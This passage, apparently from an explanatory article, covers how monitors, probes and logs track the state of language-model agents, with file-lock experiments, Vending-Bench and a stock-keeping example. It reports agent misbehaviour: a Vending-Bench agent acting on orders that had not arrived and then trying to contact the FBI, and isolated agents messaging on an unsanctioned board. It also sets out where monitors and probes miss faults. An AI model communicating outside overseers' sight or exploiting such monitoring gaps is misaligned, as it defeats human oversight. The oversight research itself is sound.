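| Yes | Commands and notes | 2.3% | 74% | 3.7% | 53% |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4% | 76% | 3.4% | 65% |

Each rate for Qwen3-8B comes from 500 episodes, and each rate for Qwen3.5-9B from 300. Mouseli and Moayedi separate the effect of generating new reasoning from the effect of retaining old reasoning:

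Δ(generate) = V(no reasoning, commands kept) − V(reasoning, commands kept)

Δ(retain) = V(reasoning, commands kept) − V(reasoning, everything kept)

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining the reasoning lowered it by a further 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 95 per cent confidence, the effect of retention was at most 7.6 per cent of the effect of generation. For Qwen3.5-9B this limit is 44 per cent, so it is much less certain that retention has little effect on violations. Retention raised that model's success rate, apparently because the agent locked report.txt more often.

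The effect of generating reasoning reflects more than what the agent wrote, because an agent that reasons also does far more computation before each command. The standing instructions also asked for reasoning in every condition, which the model could not do with reasoning off.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last value stated in the history was "locked" and no flip had followed, yet the agent tried to move the file. Most of the violations were therefore not failures to keep track of flips, which makes the 20.9 points weaker evidence about tracking a changing state than they appear. However, no agent in these runs broke the rule before the first announcement of a flip. The announcements may have disrupted the use of facts that had not changed, but the experimenters did not test this.

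Retention mattered more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven flips, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5 per cent without reasoning. With reasoning, it was 4.6 per cent when the prompt kept only commands, 4.8 per cent when it kept notes, and 1.7 per cent when it kept everything. Keeping all the reasoning lowered the rate by 2.8 points (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 5.1), but keeping only the notes did not help.

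The notes also reduced violations when the agent could not reason at the moment of decision. The experimenters took 400 saved decisions per model from episodes with reasoning and asked the model for the next command again with reasoning off. Adding the notes to the prompt cut violations from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Adding the old reasoning blocks as well made no further difference. Part of the improvement came from the models acting less often. With everything kept and no new reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files, compared with 67 when it reasoned from the commands and messages alone.

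### Notes that go out of date

To test outdated notes, Mouseli and Moayedi collected 150 situations per model in which a log file was in /logs and the agent's last note about its lock was correct. They created two versions of each situation, identical except that the latest message in one announced a flip of that file's lock, which made the note wrong.

In half of the situations, the note said "unlocked" and the flip locked the file. Moving the file helps the task without the flip but always breaks the rule after it. The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent moved the file.

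| Reasoning now | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B: no flip | Qwen3-8B: flip | Qwen3.5-9B: no flip | Qwen3.5-9B: flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No | Commands and notes | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Yes | Commands | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Yes | Commands and notes | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 31 times when the prompt kept its notes and 10 times when it didn't. Without notes, it also moved the file 10 times when the job had not flipped the lock, so the lower count is not evidence that it noticed the flip more often. Keeping the notes made the agent much more likely to move the file, and the announcement hardly reduced that likelihood.

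The paper measures update sensitivity as the difference between the two versions in how often the agent moves the file, counted as positive if the change fits the new lock state. For Qwen3-8B with notes and no reasoning, moves fell from 36 to 31 out of 75 when the flip locked the file, a sensitivity of about 0.07. When the flip unlocked the file, moves rose from 3 to 9, a sensitivity of 0.08. Averaged over both directions, reasoning raised the sensitivity from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. Reasoning had a similar effect when the prompt contained no notes, so it seems to make the agent respond to new events in general, not only to repair old notes.

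Notes helped when they were correct. When a file was locked and the note recorded the lock, keeping the notes reduced Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 19 to 3, with reasoning off. *STALE* (2026) found a related problem in assistants that remember facts about their users. Across 400 scenarios, a model could recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the new information.

Even with reasoning and notes, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. One of the experimenters read the reasoning in all 21. In every case the job had already flipped the same file earlier in the episode, and in 11 the model wrote that the job had toggled the file "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. The experimenters then labelled each announcement with its position, as in "Event after command 4", which cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The count without labels was 26 rather than 21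 because long generated texts vary between runs. The labels had no clear effect with reasoning off, and they changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, which often checked the file after a flip instead of moving it.

### What the reasoning has to contain

In another test, the experimenters took 400 saved prompts per model and changed only the text that came just before the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations | Qwen3.5-9B: violations |
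|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 attempts (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, one for each token of the model's own reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of every lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots show that extra text alone is not enough. Extra computation could still contribute, because a model that writes its own reasoning can use each new word to work out the next.

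The table of locks had a more surprising effect. It listed the correct state of every file directly before the command, yet Qwen3-8B's violations rose from 21 to 32. A smaller share of attempts broke the rule, but the agent made more than twice as many attempts. The agent issued 18 checks instead of 155, and 148 moves instead of 79, some of them on files that the table listed as locked. The equivalent in the heated box would be an agent that receives the right temperature and still chooses the wrong heater setting.

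The experimenters also swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, which neither history mentioned again. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning for that history, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. This almost matches the 45 pairs in which it moved the file when it was unlocked. Changing the history but keeping the same reasoning changed the decision in at most two pairs. Results for Qwen3.5-9B were similar, and it moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap.

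The two models behaved differently when the job had flipped the file's lock once since the opening message. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed the outdated opening value, moving the locked file in 17 of 122 pairs and the unlocked file in only 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. With swapped reasoning, the counts were 39 and 4. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 of 303 pairs, but moves of the unlocked file stayed at about 12.

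In all but one pair, editing only the explicit statements about the lock in the model's own reasoning, for example from "locked" to "unlocked", did not change whether the agent moved the file. One edited passage listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained an instruction not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. The command apparently depended more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the stated value.

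In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in a different model and task. They followed the grid-world setup of Arghal and colleagues, again with GPT-OSS-20B, on a grid where the agent has to collect a key to get through a locked door. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another and forced the model to choose a move. On average, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning received a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

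### Asking about a lock and probing for it

With reasoning off, nothing in the agent's output says what it takes the locks to be. Mouseli and Moayedi tried to find out in two ways. One was to put a question to the model, which they call a state readout. They appended "Is beta.log currently locked?", supplied the beginning of the answer, and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

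s = log p(locked) − log p(unlocked)

The other method was to train linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt. A probe adds no text and doesn't change the model's computation, whereas asking the model a question makes it process more tokens and may produce an answer that played no part in choosing the command.

The next table gives both methods' AUROC scores on locked and unlocked files. AUROC is the same ranking measure as the AUC in Jia's bug-report test. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score well below 0.5 means the method tends to give the wrong answer.

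| Method | No flip since the last stated value | Odd number of flips since then |
|---|---|---|
| Question to Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Question to Qwen3-8B, after reasoning | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Question to Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Question to Qwen3.5-9B, after reasoning | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Probes on Qwen3-8B, by layer | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.61 |

After an odd number of flips, Qwen3-8B's answers favoured the old value, which is also what an outdated note would contain. The probes lost most of their accuracy, but their predictions did not consistently favour the old value. The probe result resembles that of the login-session experiment, in which a probe on a smaller Qwen model could not distinguish two failed logins from three.

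The experimenters also compared their probes with text baselines. Accuracy, averaged over locked and unlocked cases, was 79 per cent for the probes, 77 per cent for a classifier based on word frequencies in the transcript, and 76 per cent for a rule that repeated the last stated value. The replay program was right every time, so a monitor would not need a probe here, just as it would not need one for the login page.

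There is a little evidence that the probes detected more than the words in the text. The experimenters tested them on pairs that differed in whether a file started out locked and contained one later flip of the lock. The word-frequency classifier gave the higher "locked" score to the wrong member of every pair. The Qwen3-8B probes favoured the right member in 11 to 51 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. Some layers therefore contained more than the opening value, but even the best one did no better than chance.

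All of these probes read the model before it began to reason. A probe on the reasoning tokens might do better if the model works out the lock's state while it writes. But in a task studied by Okcu and colleagues, a probe at the end of the prompt identified the agent's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time, while one at the end of the reasoning did so only 13.1 per cent of the time. The agent's moves did fit its decoded beliefs and inferred preferences better after reasoning. However, the researchers' prompt showed the whole grid, so the model had no changing state to reconstruct.

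### Why the answer and the action can disagree

Qwen3-8B tried 106 times to move files that had stayed locked, which is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect answers about locks that hadn't changed. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to move into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly said that the way was blocked, but three cases are too few to show how common this is.

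Mouseli and Moayedi looked for an explanation inside the models with activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Take two histories that differ only in whether the opening message calls a file locked or unlocked.
2. Run the model on both and record the output of interest. This is either the score s for the question or the log-probability of the command to move the file.
3. Run the unlocked version again, but replace its activations at one layer and one group of tokens with those from the locked version.
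4. Calculate how far the output moves towards that of the locked version.

The result is the recovered fraction,

R = (x(patched) − x(unlocked)) / (x(locked) − x(unlocked))

If the output is 0 for the unlocked version, 8 for the locked version and 6 after patching, R is 0.75, so most of the difference passes through the replaced activations.

For the command, much of the difference passed through the earlier messages, excluding the word that states the lock (R = 0.57 at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and 0.39 at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B). For the question, the same tokens gave at most 0.19 and 0.06 in the middle layers, while the question's own tokens gave up to 0.72 and 0.75. By the middle layers, the information behind the answer has largely collected at the question, while the information behind the command is still spread across the conversation. An experimenter can therefore change one output and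 leave the other mostly as it was.

Part of this difference may come from the design. The experimenters kept the preceding history identical in both cases, but the endings had to differ. The question and the start of its answer take up 38 tokens, while the prompt for a command ends with only a short prefix, so information can accumulate over more tokens in the question.

The recovered fraction can also be large when an output depends on an incorrect value. In pairs where the job had flipped the file once and both outputs still followed the opening value, patching the earlier messages gave R values of 0.81 and 0.86 for the command in the two models, tracing the mistake to those messages.

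The probes were an even worse guide to what the model used. A probe trained at the end of the question distinguished locked from unlocked files almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 in later layers. But replacing the activations only along that probe's direction recovered at most 2 per cent of the effect on the answer. Replacing them along a direction calculated from the average difference between paired histories recovered nearly all of the effect on the answer, but had almost no effect on the command. Okcu and colleagues similarly found that adding a direction associated with a particular move in GPT-OSS-20B produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. They note that such failures don't prove the model ignores the information, since a different edit might work.

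*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medical cases written by physicians. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, while the model flagged 45.1 per cent of the hazards in its written output. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, whereas a detection rate also depends on how readily the model flags a hazard. Even so, information that the probe could decode often failed to reach the output.

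### Other tasks and other models

The file-lock results come from one toy task and small models. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and reasoning reduced violations at every size. The reduction was 20.5 points at 8 billion parameters but 11.5 at 14 billion, because the larger model committed fewer violations without reasoning. The size of the effect in much larger models is unknown.

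Other studies have found mixed effects from retaining earlier reasoning. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that retaining it raised the scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3 to 5 per cent on a benchmark of conversations with several rounds of tool calls. Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, compared agents that continued from the same point with or without their earlier reasoning. On HotpotQA, dropping it lowered four models' rates of fully correct answers by between 9 and 23 percentage points. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, dropping it made no clear difference to the Qwen3 models' success, but GPT-OSS-20B solved 20 of 88 tasks without it and 3 with it. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash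 on four conversational tasks, and retaining earlier reasoning lowered its average score on three and raised it on one.

In the file system, every fact needed to work out a lock remains in the prompt, so retained reasoning saves the agent work but adds no information it couldn't derive again. If a scaffold deleted old messages, the agent's notes might be the only remaining record of a reading. The 0.5 points are therefore not a general estimate of the value of retained reasoning.

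### From locks to temperatures

The agent in this experiment follows a rule about a changing state, but it does not hold a quantity at a set point. The lock on report.txt comes closest to a regulated variable, because it has a target, the background job can disturb it, and the agent can correct it. However, only the lock's final state counts, and the lock command works whatever the current state is. The job makes its last flip after the sixth command, so an agent that always locked report.txt on its seventh turn would reach the target without knowing whether the file was already locked. Qwen3-8B left the file locked in 75 per cent of episodes without reasoning and in 86 to 87 per cent with reasoning.

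Outdated notes can cause the same problem in the heated box. Suppose the agent wrote "24 °C, two degrees below target" in its notes when that was true. Under the proportional rule with k = 1 and b = 0.5, the agent requests 2 units of heat, which warm the box by one degree per minute. If it keeps acting on the note, it still requests 2 units when the box is at 26, 27 and 28 °C. The prompt contains a value, a target and an error, but no feedback reaches the heater. A stored value works as feedback only if something updates it after each disturbance and the agent's next action follows the update. In the test with the table of locks, the experimenters supplied correct values, but the commands often did not follow them.

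The box is easier in one respect, because its thermometer reports the new temperature every minute, while the background job reports only that something has changed. The file-lock results are more relevant to quantities that an agent has to work out from its history, such as the accumulated error or the temperature between two widely spaced readings. One could adapt the outdated-note test to the temperature between readings. The agent's last reading would be 26 °C, and one version of the next message would add that someone had left the lid open for two minutes, at a known loss of one degree per minute. The temperature should then be 24 °C, and the proportional agent should ask for 2 more units of heat than in the version that doesn't mention the lid. This would test whether the command changed by the right amount as well as in the right direction, which a lock with only two states does not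 allow.

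## What a monitor of a deployed agent has to record and test

The file-lock agent had at most sixteen turns, and its whole history stayed in the prompt. A deployed agent may run for months. Most of its history then leaves the context, and anything that still matters has to be stored in notes, a database or the scaffold. Researchers have tested language models over such periods by having them run simulated shops, where customers keep changing the stock levels and the agent has to restore them.

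### Agents that run a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. It stocked the machine by instructing a sub-agent, a second language-model agent that stood in for a worker on site. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

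At each step the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, it could write to a scratchpad, a key-value store and a searchable collection of texts, none of which had a size limit. Backlund and Petersson scored each run by net worth, which is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. The table shows results for some of the models, each run five times.

| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
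|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

A monitor that tracked only net worth would have missed a failure of regulation in the best run. As the simulation went on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accumulated more and more products in storage. Sonnet responded to low stock in the machine by ordering new goods instead of moving the ones it already had, so nothing limited the stock in storage. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini produced a cash balance above the initial $500, and it was not the run with the highest net worth.

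Other runs collapsed. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent acted as if its orders had arrived before they had, and told the sub-agent to stock goods that weren't there. It also misread a rule and took ten days without sales to mean failure. It then announced that the business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The agent had a tool for checking the storage inventory, and using it would have corrected the first error.

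Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the failures and when the context window filled up. They take this as a sign that memory limits didn't cause the breakdowns. This is fairly weak evidence, because once the window is full, an agent can lose an important message at any later time, so failures caused by lost messages need not cluster around the moment it fills. The failures listed in the paper include forgotten orders.

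The stored notes are also hard to interpret. Sonnet wrote a long daily summary to its scratchpad, including the items sold and the state of the inventory, but never read any of it back, so the file itself did not inform later decisions. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped the model reason, and the summaries presumably stayed visible in the recent history until newer messages displaced them. Someone who inspected only the scratchpad would find a detailed record of the stock and could wrongly conclude that the agent relied on it.

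These models are old, and the benchmark has a successor, Vending-Bench 2. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and introduces a larger test. In that test, an agent runs 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with 1,372 products and one shared warehouse. Deliveries take three days, each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, and products expire. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash all ran in the same scaffold, which had a notebook that survived compaction. Four of the five did worse than a program with fixed inventory rules.

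AutoVend also shows that a shortage can look like low demand. Sales equal demand or the stock on the shelf, whichever is smaller, and the agent never learns how many customers left empty-handed. Products with fewer than five units on display also attract fewer buyers. An agent that judges demand by sales could therefore order less of a product because that product had run short. To detect this, a monitor needs records of both stock and sales.

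### Whether long-run coherence belongs to the scaffold

If fixed rules can outperform most of these models, perhaps the software around a model matters more than the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue something close to this in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They describe an agent's action as

a(t) ~ π(· | c(s(t)))

where s(t) is everything in the context and in persistent memory, c selects the part that the scaffold shows to the model, and π is the model. The model sees only c(s(t)) and retains nothing between calls. From this they conclude that error recovery and long-run coherence are properties of the scaffold, which they call the controller, and not of the model.

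The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the heated box, the error shrinks only if b·k is between 0 and 2. The scaffold determines whether the latest reading reaches the model, and the environment determines b. But if the model chooses the heater setting, k is how strongly the model responds to the reading. With b = 0.5, a model with k = 1 brings the box towards its target, while a model with k = 5 in the same scaffold makes the temperature swing more and more widely. A scaffold could catch and correct such a model, but its correction would be a response to the model's behaviour.

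Zhang and colleagues also make the more limited claim that, among models of similar ability, changing the scaffold often affects scores more than changing the model. They tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 software repairs, with two runs per combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of repairs that succeeded.

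| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The average variance due to the scaffold was 7.8 times the variance due to the model. That ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were tested. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which reduces the variance due to the model, and included a deliberately bare scaffold, which increases the variance due to the scaffold. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. They also count six reversals of rank in nine comparisons, but three equally good models ranked by chance would produce 4.5 on average. Each repair was limited to 50 steps, so the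 results provide little evidence about coherence over months.

Experiments that kept the scaffold fixed have found large differences between models. In Vending-Bench, Sonnet's average net worth was more than six times GPT-4o's. With the same prompt, Qwen-3 controlled the heated box far better than Gemma-3. These results contradict the statement that coherence isn't a property of the model, but not the limited claim, because the models differed widely in ability. Sonnet's five runs also ranged from the highest net worth of all to the 18-day collapse, even though the scaffold was the same. Chance in the model's outputs and in the simulated suppliers' replies evidently matters too, so one good run doesn't establish that an agent is reliable.

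A scaffold update can change an agent about as much as a new model can. On SWE-bench Pro, another software-repair benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. If a monitor records the model's name but not the scaffold's version, the operator could not explain such a change from its records.

### Holding the goal itself steady

A scaffold can also try to regulate the agent's goal. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as part of Agent Cybernetics, which applies six principles from classical cybernetics to language-model agents. The aim is to counter goal drift, in which observations and error messages pile up in the context and the agent begins to pursue whatever would fix the latest problem. A fast loop repeats the goal and checks for departures, to keep the goal within a stable region. If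 the departures persist, a slow loop revises the region or asks a person what to do.

For a coding agent, the fast loop would insert a summary every 20 to 50 steps. The summary would list the original specification, the finished and unfinished items, and any required conditions that fail. If the same conditions still fail after several summaries, the slow loop would take over. For a research agent, the scaffold would compare each search query with the original question and raise an alarm when their similarity falls below a threshold.

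This position paper offers no experiments showing that the loops work. The nearest evidence is that Mehta and Datta's repeated reminders of the plan made almost no difference to the number of tasks solved. That result doesn't support the idea that repetition alone keeps an agent pursuing its goal, though a plan is not quite a goal and longer runs might benefit more.

In control terms, the similarity score is the sensor for the goal, and it may be a poor one, because an order for 400 units has almost the same text as an order for 40. The fast loop also takes its reference from a stored copy of the goal, so if somebody edits that copy, each reminder will steer the agent towards the edited goal.

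### A stock-keeping agent with three faults

Suppose an agent has to keep a shop's stock of one product between 20 and 60 units. A database holds the count, which falls with each recorded sale and rises with each delivery. A notes file holds the two limits. Every evening, code in the scaffold reads the count and the limits, and calls the model if the count is less than the lower limit plus 10. The model sees both the count and the limits, and orders enough to reach the upper limit. The goods arrive before the shop opens. The shop sells 10 units a day.

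In normal operation, the evening counts are 50, 40, 30 and 20. The count of 20 triggers an order for 40 units, and the cycle repeats. The regulated variable is the number of units actually on the shelf. Its set point is the range from 20 to 60, so the error is zero anywhere in that range.

Now suppose 15 units have broken and nobody has recorded the loss. The recorded count still moves between 20 and 60, but the shelf holds between 5 and 45 units. Every order is correct for the recorded count, so the difference persists. If unrecorded losses reach 30 units, the shelf is empty when the recorded count is 30. Nothing sells after that, so the count stays at 30 and the code never calls the model again.

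If someone instead changes the limits to 10 and 30, the code calls the model only when the count is below 20, and the stock moves between 10 and 30. The loop still controls the stock as well as before, but keeps it in the wrong range.

The reorder rule can change too. If a software update turns "plus 10" into "minus 10", the code waits for a count below 10, and the shelf is empty before the code notifies the model.

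The table compares what four kinds of monitoring would reveal.

| Fault | Activation probe | Reader of written reasoning | Log of memory changes | Disturbance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong count | The recorded count, which is wrong | Sound reasoning from the wrong count | Sales and deliveries, but no loss | The fault, if the tester counts the shelf; nothing, if the tester relies on the database |
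| Edited limits | Limits of 10 and 30, which look normal unless the monitor has the approved ones | The same limits, stated as fact | The edit and its time | Stock kept between 10 and 30, but not the reason |
| Changed rule | Nothing on the evenings without a call | Nothing on the evenings without a call | Nothing, unless the log covers the scaffold's code | No order when the stock falls below 20 |

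The table assumes that the probe reads each number perfectly. Even then, the probe misses the wrong count, because the correct count is nowhere in the model's context. It also misses the changed rule, because the fault consists of calls that never happen and so produce no activations to read.

The disturbance test here is a version of the test for the controlled variable. If the tester buys 10 extra units on the second day of the cycle, the evening counts become 50, 30 and 20, and the agent orders a day early. If the tester takes 10 units off the shelf without recording it, the orders stay the same and the shelf holds 10 fewer units from then on. This shows that the agent controls the recorded count, not the actual stock. An operator can run both disturbances on a working shop, as long as the removal leaves some stock at the end of the cycle.

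A disturbance test with a shelf count detects all three faults but doesn't locate them. To locate a fault, one can follow the numbers around the loop and compare each with the next:

1. the shelf count with the database;
2. the database with the count in the model's context;
3. the limits in the context with the limits the owner approved;
4. the evenings on which the code called the model with those on which it should have;
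5. the order with the quantity that the count and limits require;
6. the delivery with the order.

The wrong count appears at step 1, the edited limits at step 3, the changed rule at step 4 and a miscalculation by the model at step 5. Each comparison needs a record that the agent's operator may not normally keep.

### The records

A monitor should record **the exact context of every call**, because the model may have received only part of the full transcript. In Vending-Bench, the transcript grew throughout the run, but the model received only the last 30,000 tokens. The record should include the standing instructions, tool descriptions, summaries from compaction, and any encrypted items, along with the model version and sampling settings. It should also include each time the scaffold decided not to call the model, with the values used in that decision.

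Such records are large but manageable. A typical Vending-Bench run consumed about 25 million tokens, or about 100 megabytes at four characters per token. Successive contexts mostly repeat one another, so a monitor can save each message once and list which messages each call contained. An operator with access to the weights can later recompute the activations from the exact context and apply a probe that didn't exist during the run. The operator can't do this for text it holds only in encrypted form.

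**A monitor has to record every version of the agent's memory and every read from it.** A log of changes shows what the agent could have looked up, but an agent may store a fact and never retrieve it. Khan and Lipizzi (2026) observed this in *Memory in the Loop*, a study of agents that can consult a memory store at every step of their reasoning. In a trip-planning conversation, the user stated five requirements early on and later asked for all of them, but the model saw only the last four messages. Four OpenAI models recalled none of the requirements without a memory store or special instructions, and an average of 3.6 to 4.8 with a store, depending on the model.

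The store never lost an entry. The agents had saved the same requirements several times in different words, building up 7 to 17 entries, and then ran a single search that returned at most eight, some of them duplicates. In all 20 runs, the final reply contained exactly the requirements the search had returned. Every omission could therefore be explained from the log of reads, but not from the contents of the store.

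Khan and Lipizzi then had the scaffold discard near-duplicates before saving them, which raised the averages to between 4.8 and 5.0. In 20 runs, the scaffold returned "saved" to the model 109 times when it had discarded the entry, so anyone who reconstructed the store from the conversation would have got it wrong. For the stock agent, the equivalent would be a transcript in which the model updates the limits and receives a confirmation, but the file doesn't change.

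The log should also record lookups that did not take place. In another experiment by Khan and Lipizzi, a model triaged 24 security alerts, half of which repeated earlier ones. The scaffold could check the store before each investigation, but only for up to 100 milliseconds per turn. When the store ran inside the same program, the agents repeated no investigations. When each lookup took an extra 110 milliseconds, no check fitted the limit, and the agents repeated 7.2 of 12 investigations on average. This result follows almost directly from the chosen limit, but it illustrates a fault that would not appear in the store's contents, because the store would have given the same answers in both cases.

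A monitor has to record **tool outputs before and after the scaffold handles them**, because scaffolds shorten, reformat and filter results before the model sees them. If the database returns a count of 20 but the context contains 200, only comparing the two versions can show whether the scaffold or the database was at fault. The monitor should also record the time of each reading, since a count that was correct in the morning can be wrong by evening. In the file-lock experiment, an outdated value often led the agent to move a locked file.

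**Scaffold settings.** Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card", a standard description of the scaffold to accompany benchmark results so that scores can be compared. It covers the execution environment and its limits, the tools, how the scaffold builds the context, the rules for retries and stopping, the logs, the checks on the model's output, and permissions. A monitor of a deployed agent needs to record the same information with every call, because any of these settings can change during a run. For the stock agent, the most important entry is the version of the reorder code.

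A monitor has to measure the regulated variable independently of the agent. Here, that means having someone count the stock on the shelf without using the database or asking the agent. How often they need to count depends on how quickly unrecorded losses build up. If the shop loses two units a week, the lowest true stock falls from 20 to zero in ten weeks, and ordering stops after about fifteen. A monthly count would find the discrepancy at eight or nine units.

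An agent's state may also be in places that nobody designated as memory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A complete log of an agent's notes file would not include such a board, but a log of its tool calls and their outputs should show that the agent used it.

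### Inferring the state from tool calls

When an operator can't measure the variable directly, a possible substitute is a state tracker, which infers the state of the environment from the agent's tool calls and their results. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, built one from a language model to test customer-service agents without programming a real database. After each tool call, the tracker reads the whole interaction so far and writes down what the database would now contain, such as a customer's balance. It changes an entry only if the tool reports that the operation succeeded.

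Three people checked 50 of the tracker's updates and, by majority vote, judged 92 per cent of them correct. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be between about 81 and 97 per cent. If mistakes carried over and occurred independently, a tracker with 92 per cent accuracy would complete ten updates without a mistake only 43 per cent of the time. To limit the accumulation of mistakes, Chuang and colleagues have the tracker start again from the full history at each step instead of updating its previous answer. They don't report how accuracy changes with the length of the history.

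Errors also spread in Chuang and colleagues' system because the simulated tools read the tracker's version of the database. A wrong entry can produce a wrong tool output, which the agent then acts on. When they replaced the tracker's model with the weaker GPT-4o, the share of conversations in which a tool returned invented information rose from 1.33 to 3.61 per cent.

A tracker faces a more serious problem in a real shop. In the simulation, the inferred state is the only state, and only tool calls change it. In a real shop, units can break or disappear without a tool call, and a monitor of regulation has to detect these disturbances. A tracker for the stock agent would add deliveries, subtract sales and reach the same wrong count as the database. For example, if a supplier reported delivering 40 units but delivered 32, the tracker would record 40.

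A tracker can still detect faults within the software. If it infers a count of 20 from the sales and deliveries while the database shows 35, something has changed the database by another route. When tools return numbers in a fixed format, an ordinary program can do this calculation without error and without a language model, as the replay program did for the file locks. A language model is useful when the information arrives as free text, such as supplier emails, but its answers then need occasional checks against a physical count.

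### The case for keeping probes

None of these records shows what happens inside the model between the context and the order. The database, the limits and the reorder code can all be correct, but the model still has to turn the stored state into an action, and it can order the wrong amount. Qwen3-8B, for example, tried to move locked files even when its context included a correct table of the locks.

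For the stock agent as described, the right order is the upper limit minus the count, so a few lines of code can reject any other quantity. A probe is more useful when no formula gives the right answer, for example if the model has to weigh a supplier's discount against the risk that the goods expire. A probe can also help explain a mistake. If the context contains yesterday's count of 30 and today's count of 20, an order for 30 units suggests that the model used the old count, and a probe might confirm this. The experimenter could test the explanation by changing yesterday's count and rerunning the call.

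A probe can also detect a bad order before the agent places it, while the log of tool calls and the shelf count reveal it only afterward. The probe for a web agent's mistakes likewise detects them before the agent acts.

The probe ranked a mistake above a valid action 80 per cent of the time, which is not accurate enough to justify blocking orders automatically. A probe with that score might catch 70 per cent of bad orders while also flagging 25 per cent of good ones. If one order in 100 is bad, only about one alarm in 36 would be correct. Such a probe could reasonably trigger a quick check, such as rereading the database or asking a second model, but people who had to investigate every alarm would soon start to ignore them.

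The three obstacles to probing apply here with some differences. The count is in the prompt, so a text baseline can copy it. The stock varies more than the temperature did in a tightly controlled box, but in the regular cycle above the code calls the model only when the count is 20, so the prompt always gives that number. The limits also stay the same for months. A probe trained only on normal operation could therefore learn to output 20 for both the count and the lower limit. To prevent this, the training data would have to include evenings with unusual sales and runs with other limits.

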